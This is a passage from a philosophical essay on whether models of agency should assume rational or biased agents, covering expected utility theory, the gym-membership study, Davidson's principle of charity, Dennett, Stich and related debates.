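# Rational or biased agents: what should a model of agency assume?

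## What does it mean for a model of agency to assume rationality?

A model of agency is an account of how a person's aims and beliefs lead to her actions. Everyone uses one, usually without stating it, to explain a friend's decision, guess what a customer will buy or judge that someone chose badly. Philosophers, psychologists and economists make their models explicit, and they disagree about how much rationality to assume. Some start with an agent who pursues her aims sensibly and treat mistakes as exceptions, while others start with people's observed behavior, including their mistakes.

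Someone pays for a gym membership every month for a year and hardly ever goes. This could be rational if she enjoys thinking of herself as a member, dislikes paying at the door enough to accept a larger bill, or knows she is lazy and pays in advance to push herself into going. Alternatively, she may have ordinary aims, to get fitter and not waste money, but overestimate each month how disciplined she will be the next. Both explanations fit her behaviour. An observer can make nearly any choice of hers seem rational by adjusting the aims attributed to her, and can attribute nearly any aims to her if free to assume whatever errors are needed to explain her choices.

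Real gym members behave like this. *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) analysed the records of 7,752 members of three American health clubs. Members on a flat monthly fee of over $70 went 4.3 times a month on average. They paid more than $17 a visit, when a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 a visit, and gave up savings of about $600 over a whole membership.

DellaVigna and Malmendier then considered explanations that assume the members are rational. Members who dislike risk might prefer a predictable bill, but the sums are too small for risk to matter much. If members wanted to avoid the nuisance of buying passes, they would have to value the few minutes it takes to fill in a form at over $70. The pleasure of belonging should be greater for people who sign up for a full year, yet members on the monthly contract were 17 percent more likely to stay beyond one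 year. Paying in advance as self-discipline could explain the overpayment, but not why monthly members let an average of 2.31 full months pass between their last visit and cancelling, at a cost of $187. It also doesn't explain why users predicted 9.5 visits a month when the actual figure was 4.17. Overconfidence about future self-control or future efficiency fits these findings better, and DellaVigna and Malmendier consider it the simplest explanation, though they grant that persuasion by the clubs' staff could also account for most of the findings.

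Reaching that conclusion required renewal records and people's own predictions. An economist who saw only the contracts and assumed that members forecast their attendance correctly would have concluded that they went at least twice a week.

### Agents, actions and aims

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent very broadly, as a being with the capacity to act. The view of action that became standard after Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson wrote on it in the 1950s and 1960s is that an event is an action if the agent did it intentionally under some description. Someone who alerts a burglar by turning on a light has acted, even though she didn't intend to alert anybody, because she turned on the light intentionally. Her aim is what she was trying to bring about, in this case a lit room. Some philosophers think the standard view is too narrow to cover all agency,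 because it explains action through beliefs, desires and intentions, and some simpler organisms seem to act without having any.

A normative model specifies how an agent ought to judge or choose, and a descriptive model specifies how agents actually do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* compares this distinction to one in arithmetic, where Peano's axioms set the standard for a correct sum and a psychologist's account of how children add is descriptive. A child who gets 7 + 8 wrong is evidence against a psychological theory on which children never make mistakes, but not against the axioms.

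### Three senses of "rational"

Much of the argument about whether people are rational comes from using one word for three things.

In the weakest sense, an agent is rational if it acts for a purpose. Anscombe and the early Davidson held that to act intentionally is to act for a reason, and that such a reason combines a goal with a belief about how to reach it. Someone who joins a gym because they want to be fit and think joining will help is rational in this sense, even if the purchase is foolish. A sneeze doesn't count because it isn't done for a reason.

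In a more demanding sense, rationality is coherence, which means that an agent's beliefs, preferences and intentions don't conflict. Decision theorists try to make this sense exact. Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, compares it to consistency in logic. Just as we can check whether beliefs are consistent without asking whether any of them is true, we can check whether preferences are consistent without asking whether they are good. Buchak splits the consistency of preferences into three parts. On a psychological reading, these are consistency in what the agent desires, in what she believes, and in how her desires and beliefs combine into preferences over acts. None of these requirements restricts what she can aim at. In the eighteenth century, David Hume drew the extreme conclusion that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on one's finger.

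In the strongest sense, a rational agent responds correctly to the reasons there are. Buchak uses "reasonableness" for the question of whether an agent's beliefs fit the evidence and whether her desires track what would satisfy her, or what is good. Hume's man, who prefers the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger, counts as coherent if his preferences are consistent, but he is not rational in this stronger sense.

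Whether the overconfident gym member is irrational depends on which of these senses of the word we use. She acts for a purpose. She may also be coherent when she signs up, because if she expects to go 9.5 times a month, a $75 fee comes to about $8 a visit, which is less than the $10 pass. But she misjudges the evidence, especially her own attendance record. On the day itself, she would rather stay on the sofa. This change of preference is incoherent only if coherence requires consistency over time, since the usual axioms apply to preferences held at one moment and allow her to change her mind.

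### Expected utility

Expected utility theory is the most developed account of coherent choice under uncertainty. To find the expected utility of an option, multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results:

EU(option) = p₁ × u₁ + p₂ × u₂ + …

The rule is to prefer the option with the highest expected utility. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, uses the example of choosing whether to spend a year living on a boat in the Caribbean. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the boat is seaworthy. Life on a seaworthy boat has a utility of 200, life on a storm-damaged one 20, and life at home 100 either way. Going to sea has an expected utility of 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, and staying at home has 100, so the rule favours the boat.

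As in the gym example, an observer cannot tell from the person's choice alone why she made it. If she stays at home, the observer may conclude that she puts the chance of a seaworthy boat below about 44%, where the two options tie. But she might instead value home at more than 110, or she might have miscalculated.

Decision theorists now mostly treat utility as a measure of preference, rather than as money or pleasure, and they determine it using gambles. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. She is asked what chance of Cardiff would make a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam exactly as attractive as Bangkok. If she answers 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale from 0 for Amsterdam to 1 for Cardiff. The scale's starting point and units are arbitrary,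 as with temperature, but the relative sizes of the gaps are meaningful.

This procedure takes for granted that she values lotteries by their expected utility. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern filled that gap in 1944 with four conditions, or axioms, on preferences alone:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
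- Transitivity: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B stands between A and C in her ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if she likes B at least as much as A, she still does after the same chance of some third outcome C enters both sides of the comparison.

One argument for transitivity is the "money pump". An agent who would swap A for B, B for C, and then C plus a small sum for A ends up with what she started with, minus the money, even though she wanted to make every trade. Completeness seems harder to defend as a requirement of rationality, because it is not obvious that a sensible person must be able to rank teaching two people to read against two people living to sixty. Continuity seems absurd to anyone who would refuse every gamble that offers $10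 against a chance of death, but the same person would probably accept the small risk of death in crossing a street to pick up a $10 note.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if one can assign utilities to the outcomes so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The statistician Leonard Savage later proved a version of this representation theorem for agents who have to supply their own probabilities.

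The theorem applies only to agents whose preferences satisfy its axioms, and whether real people's preferences do is an empirical question. In a well-known case from the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. If the utility of nothing is zero, the first preference implies that 0.34 × u($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × u($2,500), and the second implies the reverse. No assignment of utilities fits both preferences, which together violate the independence axiom. Many who accept that axiom in the abstract are still reluctant to call such people irrational.

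The theorem also doesn't establish what goes on in the agent's head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that if we can describe someone as having orderly beliefs and maximising expected utility, we can equally describe her as having disorderly beliefs and failing to maximise it. Showing that she actually maximises expected utility takes a further argument, and so does showing that people ought to satisfy the axioms.

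### Top-down and bottom-up

A top-down theorist starts from norms of reason or morality and counts behaviour as action to the extent that it meets them. Davidson, the usual example, thought that we can infer a person's beliefs and desires from her actions only by assuming that they are rationally coherent. David Lewis stated that assumption in terms of expected utility and treated it as almost true by definition. A bottom-up theorist starts from observed behaviour and tries to describe any action and any aim, whether or not it meets a norm. Herbert Simon moved in this direction when he called for replacing the perfectly informed "economic man" with an agent that has limited information and computing power.

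Both camps can agree that action has a purpose. They disagree about whether a creature that acts for purposes must also be broadly coherent, or even broadly responsive to good reasons.

The right assumption may also depend on whether the model is meant to interpret, predict or evaluate behavior. Interpreting the gym member means working out what she wanted and believed. Predicting her behavior means saying whether she will turn up on Thursday or cancel in March, and a manager with last year's attendance figures could do that fairly well without a theory of her motives. Daniel Dennett links interpretation to prediction by making successful prediction the test of when it is right to ascribe beliefs and aims at all. Evaluating her means judging whether she chose well, and a record of what people usually do doesn't help with that unless there is a standard to compare it with.

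Thoma distinguishes this third-person judgement from using a theory to guide one's own decisions. An act can meet the standard of expected utility even if the agent never calculated anything. Someone who calculates badly may come closer to the standard by using a heuristic, a simple procedure that ignores some of the information.

Working bottom-up risks counting anything as action, and any behaviour as the successful pursuit of some aim. In a broad enough sense, whatever has an effect on something else is an agent. Aims can be assigned just as freely. Suppose a person prefers b to a, c to b, and a to c, which violates transitivity. Thoma shows how a generous observer can remove the violation by splitting a into two outcomes, "a when the alternative is b" and "a when the alternative is c". The preferences are then transitive, and if the observer may always do this, nobody ever has intransitive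 preferences. Similarly, one could credit the gym member with the aim of belonging to a gym that she does not visit, which she would achieve every day. The philosopher John Broome proposes adding rational requirements of indifference, which mark some differences between outcomes as too slight to justify a preference. This solves the problem, but it reintroduces a norm into what was supposed to be pure description.

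Working top-down carries the opposite danger, that the theory won't fit real people. Savage worried about this in his own theory, because complying with it fully would require someone betting on a remote digit of π to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, every agent with a body has limited senses, limited processing speed and imperfect recall, and how far a theory of rationality should accommodate these limits is controversial.

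Buchak describes the resulting tension for those who use expected utility theory to interpret people. On their view, anyone who doesn't fit the theory is unintelligible, yet people are supposed to be intelligible and seem to violate it. She finds it more promising to make sense of a person's preferences as a whole. If a woman generally gets up at seven to run but occasionally sleeps through her alarm, we say that she prefers to exercise in the morning and treat the exceptions as lapses. This is easy because her lapses are rare. The gym members made fewer than half the visits that users predicted, so it is much less clear which part of their behaviour is the pattern and which part is the lapse.

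## Must an agent be mostly rational to have beliefs and aims at all?

Donald Davidson accepted that people make mistakes and contradict themselves, but he held that a creature whose beliefs, desires and actions mostly failed to fit together would have no beliefs or desires at all. If he was right, psychologists could never discover that people are thoroughly irrational, and the gym members' missed visits could only be lapses from a mostly sensible pattern.

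### Davidson's argument

Davidson began with the problem in the Caribbean boat example, which is that a choice alone doesn't show what someone believes or values. Suppose a man turns down $40 in cash and takes a ticket that pays $100 if a certain horse wins. He may think the horse has a 60% chance. Or he may give it only 20% but owe somebody $100 by the evening, so $40 is of little use to him. If we knew what he believed, we could work out something about how he values the money, and vice versa.

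Davidson met this problem in the 1950s, when he and the philosopher Patrick Suppes ran experiments on how people choose between gambles. Lee (2010), in *Reclaiming Davidson’s Methodological Rationalism as Galilean Idealization in Psychology*, describes the solution, which they took from Frank Ramsey's work of the 1920s. The experimenter first looks for an event E such that the subject doesn't mind which side of it she bets on. One gamble pays her $11 if E happens and nothing otherwise, and the other pays nothing if E happens and $11 otherwise. If she is indifferent between them, and if she maximises expected utility, then

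p(E) × u($11) + p(not-E) × u($0) = p(E) × u($0) + p(not-E) × u($11)

As long as she values $11 differently from nothing, this can only be true if she thinks E is exactly as likely to happen as not. The experimenter now knows one of her probabilities without knowing any of her utilities.

The experimenter can then use bets on E to measure her utilities. Suppose she is indifferent between a gamble that gives her x if E happens and y if it doesn't, and another that gives her w if E happens and z if it doesn't. Since both probabilities are one half, they cancel, which leaves u(x) + u(y) = u(w) + u(z), or u(x) − u(w) = u(z) − u(y). The difference in utility between x and w is therefore the same for her as the difference between z and y. By repeating this with other sums, the experimenter can mark off equal intervals of utility, and then use this scale and bets on other events to work out how likely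 she thinks those events are. If $11 has a utility of 1 and $0 has a utility of 0, and she is indifferent between a ticket that pays $11 only if it snows and a sum with a utility of 0.3, she gives snow a probability of 0.3.

The procedure depends on assuming that she maximises expected utility, that a given sum is worth the same to her from one gamble to the next, and that her preferences are transitive. Without such assumptions, the experimenter could explain any series of her choices by supposing that her beliefs and values shifted as needed.

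Davidson later argued that interpreting speech poses the same problem with one more unknown. Suppose someone points at a whale and uses a word we had taken to mean "fish". She may believe that whales are fish, or her word may cover everything that swims. An interpreter who has no dictionary and knows nothing of her culture can make progress only by assuming that most of what she says is true and that her beliefs are mostly consistent. Philosophers call this the principle of charity. Ludwig's *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity* explains that Davidson came to distinguish two parts of it. The principle of coherence requires the interpreter to find the speaker largely rational, and the principle of correspondence concerns the truth of her beliefs.

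Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. Behaviour is evidence for beliefs, desires and meanings only in combination.
2. An interpreter can separate them only by assuming that they largely cohere.
3. If the agent might be irrational most of the time, indefinitely many combinations fit her behaviour equally well.
4. Nobody would then be justified in attributing any particular belief or desire to her.
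5. An agent to whom nobody could justifiably attribute beliefs or desires doesn't have any.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Anomalism*, the argument depends mainly on the third step, because there is no end to the ways a person might reason badly, believe falsehoods or want strange things. For example, if the man with the betting ticket might also prefer less money to more, or back the horses he expects to lose, his choice of the ticket is no evidence of what he believes or wants.

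The move from the fourth step to the fifth is more contentious, because it treats a limit on what interpreters can know as a limit on what there is to know. Someone who thinks of beliefs as states of the brain could say that a person whose thinking is thoroughly incoherent has beliefs that nobody will ever identify. Davidson answers that a state is a belief only because it is part of a mostly coherent pattern. Ludwig illustrates this with the belief that there is a gun in the desk drawer. We wouldn't attribute it to a woman who had no idea that guns fire bullets or that drawers open, because it would be unclear what made her belief one about guns and drawers. This is a good reason to think that nobody can have a belief without having some related ones, but it doesn't yet show that most of a person's beliefs must be rational.

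### What Davidson and Suppes learned from their experiments

Before Davidson treated rationality as a condition of having a mind, he and Suppes treated it as part of a testable model in a 1957 book with the psychologist Sidney Siegel. If the model made false predictions, they would have to revise the theory, their way of applying it, or both.

In later experiments with Merrill Carlsmith, Davidson had people choose repeatedly between pairs of options. Some of their choices were intransitive at first, but over six sessions everyone gradually became almost perfectly consistent, although nobody had rewarded or corrected them. When Davidson counted the option a person chose most often from each pair as the one she really preferred, he found almost no inconsistencies, even from the start. Ramsey's theory treats preferences as fixed, so it couldn't predict that merely making choices would change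 later ones. Davidson couldn't construct a formal theory that explained this, and he gave up experimental psychology.

By 1974 he had concluded from the experiment that we can easily interpret people's choices so that they form a rational pattern. He compared preference to weight. If a scale indicated that a was heavier than b, b heavier than c, and c heavier than a, we would suspect the scale before we gave up the idea that "heavier than" is transitive. He granted that the case of preference was less extreme, but he didn't think anyone could say clearly what would convince us that a man preferred a to b, b to c, and c to a, all at the same time.

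The experiment does not obviously support this. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* counts explaining intransitive choices by learning or a change of taste as an application of the principle of charity, so an observer who explains them this way can't cite the resulting consistency as independent evidence for the principle. Adding up the choices is a better test because the totals could also have been inconsistent, as they would be for a person who usually chose a over b, b over c and c over a. But then Davidson's finding shows only that his subjects' choices were consistent overall, not that preferences must be transitive.

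Lee thinks Davidson should have kept his earlier attitude and treated rationality as an idealisation, like a frictionless plane. She finds this approach in the work of the sociologist Max Weber. Weber recommended explaining a stock exchange panic by first working out what investors would have done if they had stayed calm, and then using their emotions to explain why they acted differently. This method doesn't require investors to be calm, or even usually calm. An economist who assumes that people maximise expected utility can likewise relax the assumption when the evidence goes against it.

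The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky later avoided Ramsey's problem by stating the probabilities in their questions and assuming that their subjects believed them. According to Lee, this allowed them to recognise reversals of preference that Davidson and Suppes's method would have hidden. If someone chose one gamble on Monday and the other on Tuesday, Davidson and Suppes would have classed her as indifferent, whereas their method allowed Kahneman and Tversky to say that she had reversed her preference. Kahneman and Tversky also had to assume that their subjects understood the questions and preferred more money to less. These assumptions require far less rationality than the axioms of expected utility do, but they were enough to say what people believed and wanted.

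Davidson argued that when a man takes an apple and leaves a pear, we can't tell what he has chosen, because he may be choosing the fruit on the left, the red one, or the one he saw first. Repeating the test makes some readings more plausible, but the experimenter still has to know what the man regards as the same choice. Davidson concluded that a theory of decision needs a theory of how to interpret speech. Suppes (1985), in *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science*, replied that this is an ordinary problem of experimental design. An experimenter can swap the fruits to rule out other readings, just as a physicist rules out other causes when testing whether a certain force is moving particles in a cloud chamber. Both do this without a complete theory of everything that happens in the laboratory.

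Suppes also pointed to the many experiments on animals' preferences, for instance between sugar solutions of different strengths. If Davidson were right, psychologists couldn't draw definite conclusions from any of them, because animals can't discuss their choices. Davidson did deny that creatures without language have beliefs. Suppes thought it obvious that a dog waiting at the door expects its owner, and that a crawling child, long before it can talk, has beliefs about where it can safely go. He doubted that talk was a good guide even for adults, who often can't adequately explain their most important decisions.

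Davidson had further argued that psychology can't have serious statistical laws of the kind found in quantum physics. As a counterexample, Suppes offered a model of how children learn elementary mathematical concepts. On each trial, a child who hasn't yet grasped the concept has a fixed chance c of grasping it. Before that she answers correctly with probability p, and afterwards always. Her chance of a correct answer on trial n is therefore

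Pₙ = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − c)ⁿ⁻¹

With p at 0.5 and c at 0.2, it rises from 50% on the first trial to about 80% on the fifth. The model describes someone acquiring beliefs and makes definite predictions without assuming that she reasons well. It also describes change from one trial to the next, which Ramsey's theory could not do.

Suppes's examples count against Davidson's claims about language more than against his claims about coherence. We conclude that a rat prefers the sweeter solution because it keeps choosing it when the experimenter moves the bottles. If its choices followed no pattern, we would have no grounds for saying it had a preference.

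### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett reached a similar view by asking how we predict behaviour. Sometimes we take what he called the physical stance and use physics, as when we calculate where a ball will land. We can also take the design stance and rely on what something is designed to do, as when we predict that an alarm clock will ring at seven. For people we mostly use the intentional stance. We treat the person as a rational agent, work out what she ought to believe given her situation and what she ought to want given her needs, and predict that she will do what best serves those wants in the light of those beliefs. Suppose a colleague comes to work by train, and a rail strike means the last train leaves at five. She ought to know this, and she ought to want to get home, so we expect her to leave the office before five.

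By Dennett's test of successful prediction, there is little point in attributing beliefs to a thermostat. We could say that it believes the room is cold, but that would not help us predict its behaviour any better than knowing what it is for.

Dennett thought that irrational beliefs create a problem for this procedure. Suppose a man tells us that the lottery is fair and that his own ticket is more likely to win than any other. If we take him at his word, we have to predict what a rational agent with contradictory beliefs would do, and there is no answer. His first belief suggests that he would exchange his ticket for another one plus a dollar, and his second suggests that he might not. If we decide instead that he doesn't mean what he says, we have overruled him about his own mind. Dennett found neither option stable, and concluded that "there is no coherent intentional description of such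 an impasse".

If an agent had to be mostly rational to have beliefs, no psychology experiment could show that people systematically reason irrationally, because anyone who did so would have no beliefs, and someone with no beliefs can't be reasoning. Yet the lottery player doesn't seem so hard to predict. Most of us, knowing what people are like, would guess that he keeps his ticket.

### Stich's replies

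In *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, Stich (1985) built his main objection on guesses of this kind. We can easily describe people's errors in terms of what they believe. In a well-known experiment on testing a rule, most subjects chose the wrong cards to check. Some of them fully understood the instructions, believed their choice was right and defended it vigorously, and there is nothing unstable about describing them this way.

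Stich also offered an explanation of why irrationality sometimes does make us doubt that we have understood someone. When we attribute beliefs to people, he suggested, we assume that they resemble us in relevant ways. We can attribute the mistake with the cards to others because we can imagine making it ourselves. But when someone seems to assert an obvious contradiction, we suspect that we have misunderstood her, because we can't imagine believing it. Dennett had taken this suspicion as a sign that attributing beliefs presupposes full rationality. On Stich's account, it requires only that people be similar to us, and since we aren't fully rational, the people we interpret needn't be either.

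Dennett's second argument, which Stich had to reconstruct from hints, relied on natural selection. True beliefs generally help an animal survive, so evolution should favour ways of reasoning that generally produce them, and such ways of reasoning are rational. Humans evolved, so they must reason rationally.

Stich argued against the first part of this by describing experiments in which the psychologist John Garcia and his colleagues gave rats food or water with a distinctive flavour, then exposed them to enough radiation to make them ill. After a single episode, the rats strongly avoided that flavour, and other laboratories found the same effect when the radiation came as much as 12 hours after the meal. The rats didn't learn to avoid the cage where they had eaten, or pellets of an unusual size. If they had eaten two foods before falling ill, they tended to avoid the more novel one rather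 than the more recent. They behaved as if they believed that anything with the flavour they avoided would make them deathly ill.

In the laboratory this belief was false, since the radiation had caused the illness. Stich suspected that it is usually false in the wild as well, because rats presumably catch many illnesses that have nothing to do with food. He had no figures on this, but his argument doesn't depend on them, since evolution could favour the habit even if most of the rats' conclusions were false. A rat loses little by avoiding a harmless food, but eating a poisonous one may kill it. One might object that an aversion is not a belief. Stich answered that natural selection could produce over-cautious ways of forming beliefs for the same reason that it produces over-cautious aversions.

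He also rejected the second part of the argument, that a way of reasoning is rational if it generally leads to the truth. One species of toad learns after a single trial to avoid a noxious millipede, but will keep swallowing lead shot rolled past it until it is too heavy to jump. Its habit of eating small moving things serves it well in a pond. People also apply rules of thumb to problems the rules don't suit, and reasoning that used to be reliable can become plainly bad.

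These replies are convincing against Dennett's claim that believers must be completely rational, but less so against Davidson. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics such as Stich start with a person whose beliefs we already know and then describe a mistake, whereas Davidson asked how we could know any of her beliefs in the first place. We can say that a subject in the card experiment is wrong about which cards to check only because we assume she knows what a card is, understands the question and is trying to answer it. Ludwig cites the philosopher Ernest Sosa, who said that inferring from such experiments that people aren't rational is like inferring that we can't see because human eyesight falls short of some superhuman standard.

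Stich's idea of similarity doesn't remove this requirement either. People are fairly coherent in most of what they do, so anyone who resembles them closely enough to count as having beliefs will be fairly coherent too. Davidson could easily attribute beliefs to a visitor from another planet who reasoned flawlessly, but Stich would need to say which similarities to people matter.

### Five degrees of charity

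How reluctant should a social scientist be to call someone irrational? Thagard and Nisbett (1983), in *Rationality and Charity*, distinguished five policies, from the weakest to the strongest:

1. Don't assume in advance that people are irrational.
2. Don't give the view that they are irrational any head start over other interpretations.
3. Don't judge them irrational unless you have an account, supported by evidence, of what they are doing when they depart from the norm.
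4. Judge them irrational only if the evidence is overwhelming.
5. Never judge them irrational.

Each of these five policies can apply to translating what people say, describing how they draw conclusions, or explaining what they choose, which makes fifteen principles of charity. Someone could reasonably be strict about translation and relaxed about choice, or the reverse. Thagard and Nisbett defended the third policy and rejected the fourth and fifth in all three areas.

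Thagard and Nisbett argued that some people a translator deals with really do mean to contradict themselves. Hegel wrote that a moving thing is both here and not here at the same moment. He was deliberately challenging the principle of contradiction, and he used the German words for "and" and "not" in such familiar ways that no other translation would be right. A translator who made him consistent would misrepresent him. Thagard and Nisbett also cited the Nuer of East Africa, who reportedly say that a light over the swamp is spirit but deny that spirit is a light over the swamp. This case is weaker because, as Thagard and Nisbett admitted, a critic can always say that the anthropologist mistook the meaning of "is".

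For inference, they relied on experiments in which people repeatedly make the same statistical errors. If the errors are frequent and follow a pattern, it may be simpler to describe a rule of thumb that people use, and explain the errors by it, than to assume that everyone reasons correctly underneath and something keeps interfering. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen took the latter view when he compared errors of reasoning to slips of grammar, but a theorist who follows him has to invent one interference after another to explain such errors.

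Thagard and Nisbett conceded that the case for charity is stronger when explaining choices. Many beliefs and desires lie behind any action, so it is nearly always possible that one of them would justify it. When people bet badly in an experiment, for example, they might be playing for amusement or self-esteem rather than money. Thagard and Nisbett answered that such explanations may be correct but need independent evidence. DellaVigna and Malmendier tested rational explanations of the gym members' behaviour in this way before they turned to overconfidence.

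The third level has the advantage of requiring an explanation rather than a quantity of evidence. Many findings that people violate a norm may show only that the norm is wrong or that the experiments are badly designed. If we also know what people are doing instead, we can predict when they will go wrong and perhaps teach them to do better. The first two levels are too weak to prevent hasty accusations of irrationality, and the last two would rule out or delay discoveries about how people think. Thagard and Nisbett thought that strong charity could also do social harm, because if we presume that everyone who disagrees with us reasons perfectly, we are likely to blame the disagreement on selfishness or bad character.

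They found Davidson's version astonishingly strong, because he held that to understand others "we must count them right in most matters". They objected that we can understand the belief that swamp light is spirit without supposing that any of the belief system it comes from is true. They also endorsed the philosopher Colin McGinn's objection that we can see which objects a person is dealing with, which gives us some idea of what her beliefs are about before we assume that they are true.

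McGinn's objection weakens the principle of correspondence, but the example of the swamp light is less effective. To say that the Nuer hold this belief, we have to suppose that they know what a swamp is and can tell light from darkness. Davidson's principle applies to a person's beliefs as a whole, while the five levels determine how readily we should attribute particular errors to her. An anthropologist could accept both, assuming that the Nuer are right about most everyday things but still concluding, once she could explain what they were doing, that they contradict themselves about spirits.

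### A minimum or an ideal?

Davidson sometimes wrote as if the interpreter should make people out to be as rational as possible. He said we should try for a theory on which a person is consistent, believes truths and loves the good, by our own standards. On a weaker reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Richard Grandy, the interpreter should avoid attributing errors she can't explain. If a man had bad information or only a minute to decide, we should expect him to make the mistakes we would make in his position, rather than credit him with true beliefs he had no way of acquiring.

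The argument from too many interpretations supports only the weaker reading. It shows that we have to exclude most of the ways a person might be irrational, because otherwise nothing she does will favour one interpretation over another, but it doesn't show that we must exclude every error we could. How much rationality we need to assume also depends on how exact we want to be. We can say that the man with the betting ticket gives his horse a reasonable chance if we suppose only that he likes money and wasn't trying to lose, but we need nearly all the assumptions in Ramsey's method to say that he gives it a probability of 0.6.

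In the 1980s, Christopher Cherniak argued that an agent needs some minimum of coherence to have beliefs. If a creature never drew any of the obvious conclusions from its beliefs, or never acted on them, we would have no reason to say that it had them. But perfect coherence can't be a condition of having beliefs, because no finite creature could achieve it. We have limited time, memory and computing power, which Cherniak called the finitary predicament, and even checking for consistency can exceed those limits. For example, a truth table for beliefs built up from just 100 independent simple statements would have 2¹⁰⁰ rows, or roughly 10³⁰. Checking them all at a billion rows a second would take about 40 trillion years.

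We also don't ordinarily expect such checks. The logician Gottlob Frege tried to base arithmetic on axioms that turned out to be inconsistent, and Ludwig remarks that nobody calls him irrational for failing to notice. Most of us would be more inclined to call someone irrational if they noticed a contradiction and carried on as before.

Philosophers disagree about what this minimum of coherence includes. Cherniak, and later Stich, argued that no particular inference is required of every thinker, because we can imagine people who find our hardest inferences easy and our easiest ones hard. Ludwig doubts that such people are possible. If someone can't infer that it is raining from "it is raining and windy", she doesn't seem to have the concept "and", so we would have no basis for saying she believes that it is raining and windy. If Ludwig is right, a few very simple inferences are compulsory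 for anyone who has the concepts they involve, but almost all of probability theory and decision theory is still optional.

Ludwig wants to require more of an agent than a handful of simple inferences. He admits that the links between concepts don't prevent someone from having many inconsistent beliefs or reasoning badly most of the time. But he also argues that as we imagine a person becoming more incoherent step by step, we become less sure that she is an agent at all. That seems true, but it leaves the boundary vague, as he grants, and an intuition about extreme cases can't settle how incoherent an ordinary person can be and still count as an agent.

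The ideal of perfect rationality is itself a problem because the norms of rationality can conflict. Davidson's examples include following the rules of logic, accepting the hypothesis best supported by one's total evidence, changing as few beliefs as possible when something unexpected happens, and acting on one's judgement of what is best all things considered. A person with an hour to decide can't fully follow all of these norms, and Davidson never ranked them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alison McIntyre argued that acting against one's considered judgement can even be more rational than following it, because the judgement may be mistaken. If there is no single answer to what a perfectly rational person would do, an interpreter can't simply attribute the beliefs and aims that come closest to that ideal.

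Local errors that we can explain are therefore compatible with the minimum of rationality, and Davidson expected to find them. Errors would undermine that minimum only if they became so common and varied that we no longer knew what the person was thinking about. Errors that follow a known pattern are the least likely to do so, because they help us interpret the person. If we learn that a friend always underestimates how long a journey will take, we can use the time she leaves home to work out when she hopes to arrive.

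### Davidson on irrationality

Davidson had to explain how irrationality is possible, and he defined it narrowly. He counted a person as irrational only when her beliefs, desires and reasoning conflict with her own standards, not when she merely disagrees with the interpreter. Someone who has never accepted the rules of probability may be ignorant of them, but she is not irrational in this sense when she breaks them. This definition protects his argument, since we can't say that a person has fallen short of her own standards unless she mostly keeps to them. It also excludes many of the errors psychologists have catalogued.

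A man who decides that it would be best to go to bed but stays up to watch another episode is irrational by his own standards. So is someone who deceives herself by ignoring part of her evidence. In the early 1980s, Davidson explained such cases by borrowing Freud's idea of a divided mind. He proposed that the mind has partly independent parts, each more consistent than the whole. One part contains the man's desire to sleep and his good reasons for it, and another contains his desire to know how the story ends. The second part can move him without giving him a reason that he accepts on reflection. Contradictory beliefs can also coexist if they belong to different parts, though Davidson thought nobody could consciously believe an outright contradiction.

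Lee finds this solution somewhat ad hoc. It suits a person torn about going to bed, but it would also have to cover people who reverse their preference between two gambles when someone describes the same outcomes in different words. Davidson would have to say that one part of the mind responds to the first description and another part to the second, and he never worked out such an account. He later returned to saying that thought must largely conform to logic and decision theory.

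Dividing the mind also raises the question of how rational each part has to be. Gibson (2010), in *Freud, Modularity, and the Principle of Charity*, identifies several principles in Davidson's work. One requires the interpreter to make a person as rational as possible, while another requires only that the person pass a threshold of rationality. A third requires rational competence, which performance may fail to show, and a fourth applies to the separate compartments of the mind. Gibson argues that a mental module, a part of the mind with its own function, could be too irrational to satisfy such principles and still contain beliefs and desires. His example is Freud's id, which fulfils infantile wishes without regard for the norms of reason. Without claiming that Freud was right, Gibson argues that if such a module is even scientifically possible, rationality can't be a necessary condition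 of having beliefs and desires.

Davidson could reply that what happens in such a module isn't belief or desire. Or he could say that we understand the module's wishes only because they belong to a person whose other beliefs and desires we can already interpret. The second reply is more plausible. It preserves the claim that the person as a whole must be minimally rational, but it gives up the idea that every part of the mind must be more rational than the whole.

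## Can action be defined by the norms it ought to meet?

If Davidson's argument from interpretation works, anyone who has beliefs and aims must be at least minimally coherent. Constitutivists go much further and hold that norms of reason, and perhaps of morality, follow from what it is to act, so that anyone who acts intentionally is already committed to them. If they are right, a top-down theorist needs no separate argument that people ought to be rational or good.

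Chess is the usual example. Katsafanas (2018) argues in *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons* that someone who moves the pieces legally but doesn't try to achieve checkmate isn't playing chess. Checkmate is the game's constitutive aim, meaning that everyone who plays chess has this aim and that having it is part of what makes the activity chess. Players usually have other aims too, such as teaching a child a new move. Some play to lose, which Katsafanas treats as a more complicated activity in which a further aim overrides the aim of checkmate.

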